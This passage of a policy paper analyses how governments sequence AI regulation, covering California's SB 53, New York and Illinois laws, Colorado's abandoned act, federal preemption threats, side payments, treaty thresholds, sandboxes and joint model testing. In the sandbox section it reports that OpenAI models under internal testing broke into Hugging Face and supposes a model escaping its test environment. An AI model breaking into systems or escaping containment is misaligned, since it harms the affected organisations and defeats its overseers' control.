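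This is the best evidence of learning in the sequence. California had a law, an incident showed a gap in it, and the state moved towards stricter rules. But California was learning from its own law, as Europe did with the AI Act. The attack also shocked everyone at once, so a state with no law could have drawn much the same conclusion about the danger. The only lesson that depended on having SB 53 was that its definition does not cover a break-in.

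New York and Illinois copied that definition, including the gap, in laws that take effect in January 2027. If the two legislatures change the definition and cite the Hugging Face attack, that will be good evidence that followers learn from a leader's results. If they leave it unchanged, the copying will look more like what happened with California's Fair Trade Law, which other states copied along with its typographical errors.

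### Did any developer leave?

In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. There is no sign that a developer has left the state, or kept a model from its residents, because of SB 53, but nobody seems to have studied the question properly. According to Newsom's orders, 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies were based in California in May 2026 (Governor of California (2026)) and 32 in September. The drop could reflect a new ranking, and most of these companies are too small for SB 53's heavier duties.

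Developers would also gain little by leaving, because they want customers in all three states. For that reason, Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to treat the three laws as a national standard. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now backs the stricter New York and Illinois laws, which suggests it has no serious plan to avoid them.

The loss from acting alone, *F* in the model, therefore seems small for a disclosure rule. The evidence does not cover Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, or a shutdown requirement. The clearest case in 2026 of a government keeping models from users came from the US federal government, which used export controls on 12 June to block non-citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

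### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado's 2024 act instead addressed discrimination by "high-risk" systems, which help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would have required the companies that make and use these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to assess each system's effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it that May, but said he had reservations about a patchwork of state rules and hoped the legislature would improve the act.

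The act was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 legislators could not agree on changes, so they postponed it to the end of June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, arguing that it violated free speech, and the federal Justice Department joined the case. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement that drops the general duty of care and the assessments. From January 2027, companies must instead tell people when an automated system is involved and explain decisions that go against them.

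Other states learned from Colorado's act which definitions companies found unworkable, how much opposition to expect, and which constitutional arguments an opponent would use. They did not learn whether those arguments would succeed, because Colorado replaced the act before a court decided the case. They also did not learn whether the act would have reduced discrimination.

The lessons were also one-sided, because companies can estimate compliance costs and complain about them before a law applies, but nobody can show that the law has prevented unfair decisions until it takes effect. A law that a state abandons early will therefore tend to look worse than it was.

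Suppose, for example, that governments give a rule a 60 percent chance of working, as in the core model, and that lobbying kills 60 percent of good rules and 80 percent of bad ones before they apply. After seeing a rule die this way, another government should lower its estimate from 60 to about 53 percent. This small change cuts a leader's expected gain from 2 to 0.6 and raises the average delay before either of two governments tries the rule from 8 years to about 35.

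Other states lost interest in laws like Colorado's. In March 2025 Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas cut a broad proposal down to one that mainly bans intentional discrimination. After the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, MultiState (2025), which tracks state bills, had predicted that laws like Colorado's would dominate 2025. Instead, they made little progress, and SB 1047's approach returned. Virginia's veto came before Colorado first postponed its law, so it cannot have been a reaction to that delay. Both states may have been responding to the same objections from the same companies.

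### The threat from Washington

Under the US Constitution, Congress can override state laws. Lawyers call this preemption, which is unrelated to a preemption race. Congress had passed no general AI law by December 2026, but both Congress and the White House had repeatedly threatened to stop the states from regulating AI.

| | Federal step | State laws at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 2025 | Congress debates a ten-year ban on state AI rules, then drops it | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, and Wiener expands SB 53 |
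| December 2025 | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| March 2026 | The White House proposes a light national law that would override state ones | New York enacts its amended version |
| June 2026 | A House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years | Illinois completes SB 315 |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban from a budget bill on 1 July 2025. Republicans tried to revive it in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed. The December order, a substitute for the failed legislation, set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal funds, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and Phillips-Robins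 and Singer doubt that the commission can either.

The argument for an override is that state AI laws affect other states, so they aren't contained experiments. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". He was mainly criticising California's privacy rules on automated decisions, but the point is stronger for frontier AI, since a developer trains one model for the whole country. The objection is weaker against a law like SB 53, which adds paperwork but doesn't make anyone redesign a product. Even the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, although Rinehart, also at that institute, had argued for waiting.

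### How a threat can slow a state or hurry it

In the core model, leading is worth 2 on average. Suppose Congress might now override a state's law before it has done any good, when the state has already spent 4 on it. If the chance of this is *q*, leading is worth

2(1 − q) − 4q

which reaches zero when *q* is one third. Above that, a state will not pass a law it would otherwise have thought worthwhile.

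But when Congress writes the national rule, it may borrow from states that already have one. Suppose this would be worth 9 to the state whose text Congress used. An override would then bring that state a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 4, and leading would be worth 2(1 − q) + 5q. With an even chance of an override, that is 3.5, compared with 2 if an override were impossible, so the threat makes passing the law more attractive. The state also has a reason to hurry, because it gets the 9 only if it acts before Congress does.

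There are examples of both effects. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed the state's transparency bill, and they did not pass it before the session ended. Federal pressure may also have helped to end Colorado's first act, which the December order had criticised, but the state had been trying to weaken that act long before the order.

Utah is a Republican state, and a Republican White House has more influence over legislators of its own party, which could also explain why only states under Democratic control have frontier AI laws. Republican states may be no less worried about AI, but more exposed to pressure from this president. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning. In California, openly defying him may even have been politically helpful. Newsom's office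 responded that the December order "advances corruption, not innovation" (Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025)).

SB 53 best shows why a state might hope to shape a national rule. A leaked draft of the December order named it as a burdensome law, but the published version did not. Six months later, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published the draft bill with the three-year override. CSIS found that the bill's section on frontier AI uses the same core duties as the state laws, though one safety group said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

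OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for reaching a national law by having states adopt compatible rules while Congress debates. Nathan Calvin, who has followed the company's lobbying on SB 53, replied that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me".

Illinois has tried to influence the terms of any federal standard. All three laws let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own, but Illinois will do so only if the federal standard requires audits at least as strict as those in its law. This gives developers who want a single set of rules a reason to accept federal audits. This condition would have no force if Congress overrode the Illinois law outright.

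The threat also affects what states write. In Callander and Harstad's model, districts that expect a central government to pick one rule compete to supply it. The states have instead converged on one text. That makes sense as a defence, because the main complaint against state laws is that companies cannot follow dozens of different ones. Phillips-Robins and Singer argue that New York's alignment with California weakens this complaint. But states that all pass the same law can learn less from one another. If two states had adopted New York's original ban on unreasonably risky releases, the country would eventually have learned something about how such bans work.

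### What Congress might do next

Federal policy began to shift before the November 2026 elections. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then said the administration was studying an order that would require such models to be "proven safe" before release. The order Trump signed in June was much weaker. It created a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to models before release. Five leading developers had already agreed to let a federal centre test their models. Developers can end this access whenever they like, as they can with Britain's institute.

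Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and thinks it could come early in 2027. Trump would have to sign it, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto.

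Congress could pass a national law before the state laws have produced any results. If it passed the three-year override in the first half of 2027, it would suspend Illinois's audits before the first one took place, unless it required audits of its own. Congress would then be choosing among state laws based on their text and their popularity with developers, much as New York did in 2025.

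## What arrangements would make it worthwhile to go first?

When *F*, the loss from acting alone, is 3, the first of two governments to pass the rule loses 1 on average and the second gains 5.4, so neither goes first and both get nothing. To change this, governments can compensate whichever goes first, promise to act together, reduce the loss from a failed rule, or share more evidence.

### Paying the leader

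If the follower pays the leader between 1 and 5.4, both end up better off than if neither had acted. With a payment of 3.2, each ends up with 2.2, so they have no reason to argue about who goes first. With ten governments, the nine followers could cover the leader's loss by paying about 0.11 each.

Countries rarely make such payments, partly because nobody can enforce them. Industrial countries have paid poorer ones billions less for climate policy than they promised, notes Ethan Kapstein, whose research is summarised by Princeton's school of public affairs (SPIA). He finds that payments are more credible when they cost little, and that they may fail when countries can enjoy the benefits without paying. That is a problem for a first AI law, because the follower can wait to see whether it works and then copy it for free. If the follower pays in advance, the leader may take the money and pass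 a weak law.

Ecuador offered to leave more than 840 million barrels of oil under its Yasuní national park if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, half the oil's market price (PBS, 2013). By the end of 2012 the fund for these payments held only $6.5 million, and the president gave up the plan in August 2013. Michigan Public (2013) summed up the main objection as "Pay us or we'll shoot the trees." Ten years later Ecuadorians voted to stop drilling there without the money.

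A government that asked for money to regulate AI would raise the same suspicion, since it might have passed the law anyway. It would also have a reason to exaggerate *F*. *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation* (Harstad, 2007) models two regions that bargain without knowing everything about each other. Payments help them fit the policy to local conditions, but also create conflict that causes delay. Under some conditions, the regions do better if neither may offer payments.

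Within a country, the central government can pay states to go first. In 2009 the US Department of Education began Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion contest that rewarded states for adopting, or promising to adopt, certain school reforms. By 2014 the winning states had adopted 88 percent of the rewarded policies, according to Education Next's *Results of President Obama's Race to the Top*. States that applied and lost had adopted 68 percent, and those that never applied 56 percent. All three groups had adopted few of these policies before the contest. California passed several reforms to improve its chances and did not repeal any of them after winning nothing.

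A contest can therefore persuade many governments to act, including some it never pays. But these figures only measure how many policies were adopted, so they don't show whether schools improved. For AI, it might be wiser to pay the first government to regulate to collect and publish data on how its law works. This would also partly answer the extortion objection, because a government that would have passed the law anyway might not have paid for a careful evaluation that mostly helps others.

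### Acting only if others do

A minimum-participation clause keeps an agreement from binding anyone until enough governments have joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a clause requiring at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals, according to UNEP's *Article 16*. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the clause allowed.

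In the two-government example, a clause that brings the rule into force only if both join removes *F*, because neither government ever has the rule alone. It also removes the temptation to wait, because a government that stays out can no longer gain 5.4 by watching the other's trial. There will be no trial, so it gets nothing instead of the 2 it would get by joining.

The drawback is that no government learns from another before acting, so if the rule fails, it fails everywhere at once. This matters more when there are more governments. The table shows this for ten governments with *F* = 3, assuming that three acting together are enough to stop firms leaving.

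| Arrangement | Total expected gain | Governments that suffer if the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| None, so nobody acts | 0 | 0 |
| All ten act together | 20 | 10 |
| Three act together and seven may follow | 43.8 | 3 |
| One acts, with compensation, and nine may follow | 47.6 | 1 |

The best threshold is therefore the lowest one that makes leaving pointless for firms. But a low threshold brings back the waiting game, because each government would rather be one of the seven that stay out than one of the three that join. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, similarly criticizes the clause in real treaties for helping countries to coordinate but giving them little reason to join. More countries usually join than the clause requires, so a country that stays out does not stop the treaty from taking effect. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside the treaty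 as another way to deter free-riding.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights already has a minimum-participation clause. It takes effect after five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, more than two years after the first countries signed. Only the EU had ratified, and because it is not a member, the treaty still needed ratification by three members and one other party.

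The EU had to do little that was new, because it declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act. The threshold for bringing the convention into force also ignores size, so the EU, Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay would be enough to meet it, although most companies that build frontier models are American. The Montreal clause avoided this problem by setting a threshold for consumption as well as for the number of countries.

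### Making failure cheaper

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review date only requires someone to review the law, which stays in force unless the legislature changes it. A regulatory sandbox lets a few companies test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. All three can lower *L*, the loss if a rule fails.

With no investment flight, halving *L* from 10 to 5 raises the value of leading from 2 to 4 and cuts the average delay before the first of two governments acts from about 8 years to a year and a half. With *F* = 3, the leader would gain 1 instead of losing 1, so it would no longer need a payment.

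But a short trial may not reveal much. Suppose a country has four serious AI incidents a year on average, and a rule that works would halve that number. Even if the rule did nothing, a one-year trial would have a 24 percent chance of seeing two or fewer incidents. In a three-year trial, the chance of six or fewer would be only 5 percent.

Ten years can be too short to learn whether a law works. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons and large ammunition magazines for a decade. People could keep the ones they already owned, so millions stayed in circulation. In 2004 an evaluation funded by the Justice Department concluded that it was still too early to judge firmly how the ban had affected gun crime. Congress let the ban expire that September. An AI law that exempted every existing model could have the same problem.

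Sunset clauses can also fail to end laws. In 2006 Congress made permanent most of the surveillance powers it had set to expire when it passed the Patriot Act in 2001. Companies may dislike not knowing whether a rule will last. Biogen chose Cambridge, Massachusetts, because the argument over the city's rules was finished. A review date offers more stability, but it will not remove a bad law if the legislature is deadlocked.

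The best evidence on sandboxes comes from Britain's scheme for financial firms. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, estimated that companies raised about 15 percent more capital as a result of entering it. That benefit is much smaller than the raw gap in investment between companies that completed the scheme and their peers. Neither figure measures how much the regulator learned.

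Utah is an early example of a government learning from an AI sandbox. Its 2024 AI law created an office that can relax rules for a company during a trial, and the office chose mental health as its first subject. In March 2025 the state passed a law on mental health chatbots that drew on the office's work. Legislators also extended the 2024 law, which was about to expire, until 2027.

The main objection to sandboxes for frontier AI is that limiting the number of customers does not limit every danger. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no customers, because the company was still testing them internally. A sandbox suits a chatbot for patients better than a model that might escape from its test environment. Governments could still use small trials to compare reporting forms or audit methods, where a mistake would do little harm.

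### Trials designed to teach other governments

A state that tries a policy for its own benefit may not produce evidence that others can use. Wiseman and Owen (2018), in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, argue that a policy experiment needs a hypothesis, deliberate differences between places, and some control over other causes. Someone must also collect and publish the data, then repeat the trial with variations. States have little reason to do all this, because their officials already believe in the policy and data collection takes money from the programme while much of the benefit goes to neighbours.

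Wiseman and Owen's best example is Jobs-Plus, an American programme that ran from 1998 to 2003 and helped people in public housing find work. The federal housing department and its partners chose the cities, then used a lottery to decide which housing developments got the programme and which served as a comparison. In the four places that carried it out fully, residents' earnings rose by 16 percent, or about $1,300 a year, and the effect lasted at least seven years. Residents also relied much less on welfare. Without the comparison developments, people would probably have credited the programme for this too, but the comparison suggested that changes in the national economy were the likely cause.

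In the model, a central designer ends the waiting game by choosing which government regulates first. It also makes the lessons from that government's experience more transferable to others. Greater transferability alone would lengthen the wait, but it is a pure gain once the leader is chosen.

The frontier AI laws of California and New York show how hard it is to learn from differences that governments did not coordinate. The effects of their different deadlines for reporting an incident are hard to compare because the same few developers must obey both laws. A developer that has prepared a report for New York can send it to California the same day. A central designer could not assign developers to different states. It could draw lots to decide which developers face an outside audit first, but with so few developers, the results would provide only weak evidence.

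Wiseman and Owen argue that, despite possible objections about fairness, an agency can legitimately treat similar companies differently on purpose if it follows the law and research ethics, gives reasons, and answers to elected politicians and courts. A harder problem is that a central government may prefer to impose one rule, as in Callander and Harstad's contest, or to cancel state laws, as Congress has threatened to do. Countries would have to agree on a design voluntarily, perhaps starting with common definitions of an incident so that their data are comparable.

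### Shared testing by AI institutes

National AI institutes already cooperate on a smaller task, measuring what models can do. Their network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance on good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance explains how outside evaluators should choose tests, bring out a model's full abilities, and make results comparable. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

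They have also run three joint testing exercises, the third on agents. UK AISI names participants from nine members in that exercise, and the United States is not among them.

Shared tests could change *p*, the probability governments assign to a rule working, and even a small rise in *p* shortens the wait considerably. Reassuring results could just as easily lengthen the wait, with good reason. Sharing would also make other countries less likely to mistake a well-informed government's inaction for good news, because they would have seen the same evidence.

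But testing a model does not show whether a law works. The network also has no power to make developers cooperate or governments act, and its purpose has narrowed. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it dropped "safety" from its name and changed its mandate to focus on measurement and evaluation, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Two months later, in a statement from NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, the US institute promised to keep advocating for American interests and high scientific standards in the network.

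The narrower purpose may help governments that disagree about regulation stay in the network. They could also use the network's tests to make conditional promises, such as requiring outside audits once a model passes an agreed level of hacking ability. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which results would change a decision. If governments answered that question publicly before a test, they would find it harder to ignore the result.

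### When there may be no time to take turns

The most serious objection to any sequence of trials is that frontier AI could cause harm across borders before the first trial ends. The technology may also change so fast that the results are out of date when they arrive.

In the model, the first part of this objection succeeds if waiting would allow enough expected harm. Without investment flight, two governments together gain 3.4 more by taking turns than by both acting today. Both should therefore act now if doing so would prevent more than 3.4 worth of additional expected harm during the follower's year without a rule. A 1 percent chance of preventing an accident that would do 340 worth of harm would reach that threshold. The threshold is more likely to be met when harm crosses borders, because the leader also suffers from an accident in the follower's country.

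But governments can learn without taking turns. They can try different audit methods at the same time and exchange results every few months. They can also all adopt a cheap reporting rule while one of them tests an expensive licence. Results about how to run an audit, rather than how one model behaves, may still be useful after the models have changed.

These replies do not work for a rule meant to prevent a single catastrophic release. For such a rule, acting together is worth giving up the early lesson, and a minimum-participation clause is the better tool. Britain could propose one when it pursues global AI rules through the G20 in 2027. The Montreal Protocol's threshold was two-thirds of consumption, and the closest equivalent for AI would be a share of the computing power used to train frontier models. No group of countries could reach two-thirds of that without the United States.
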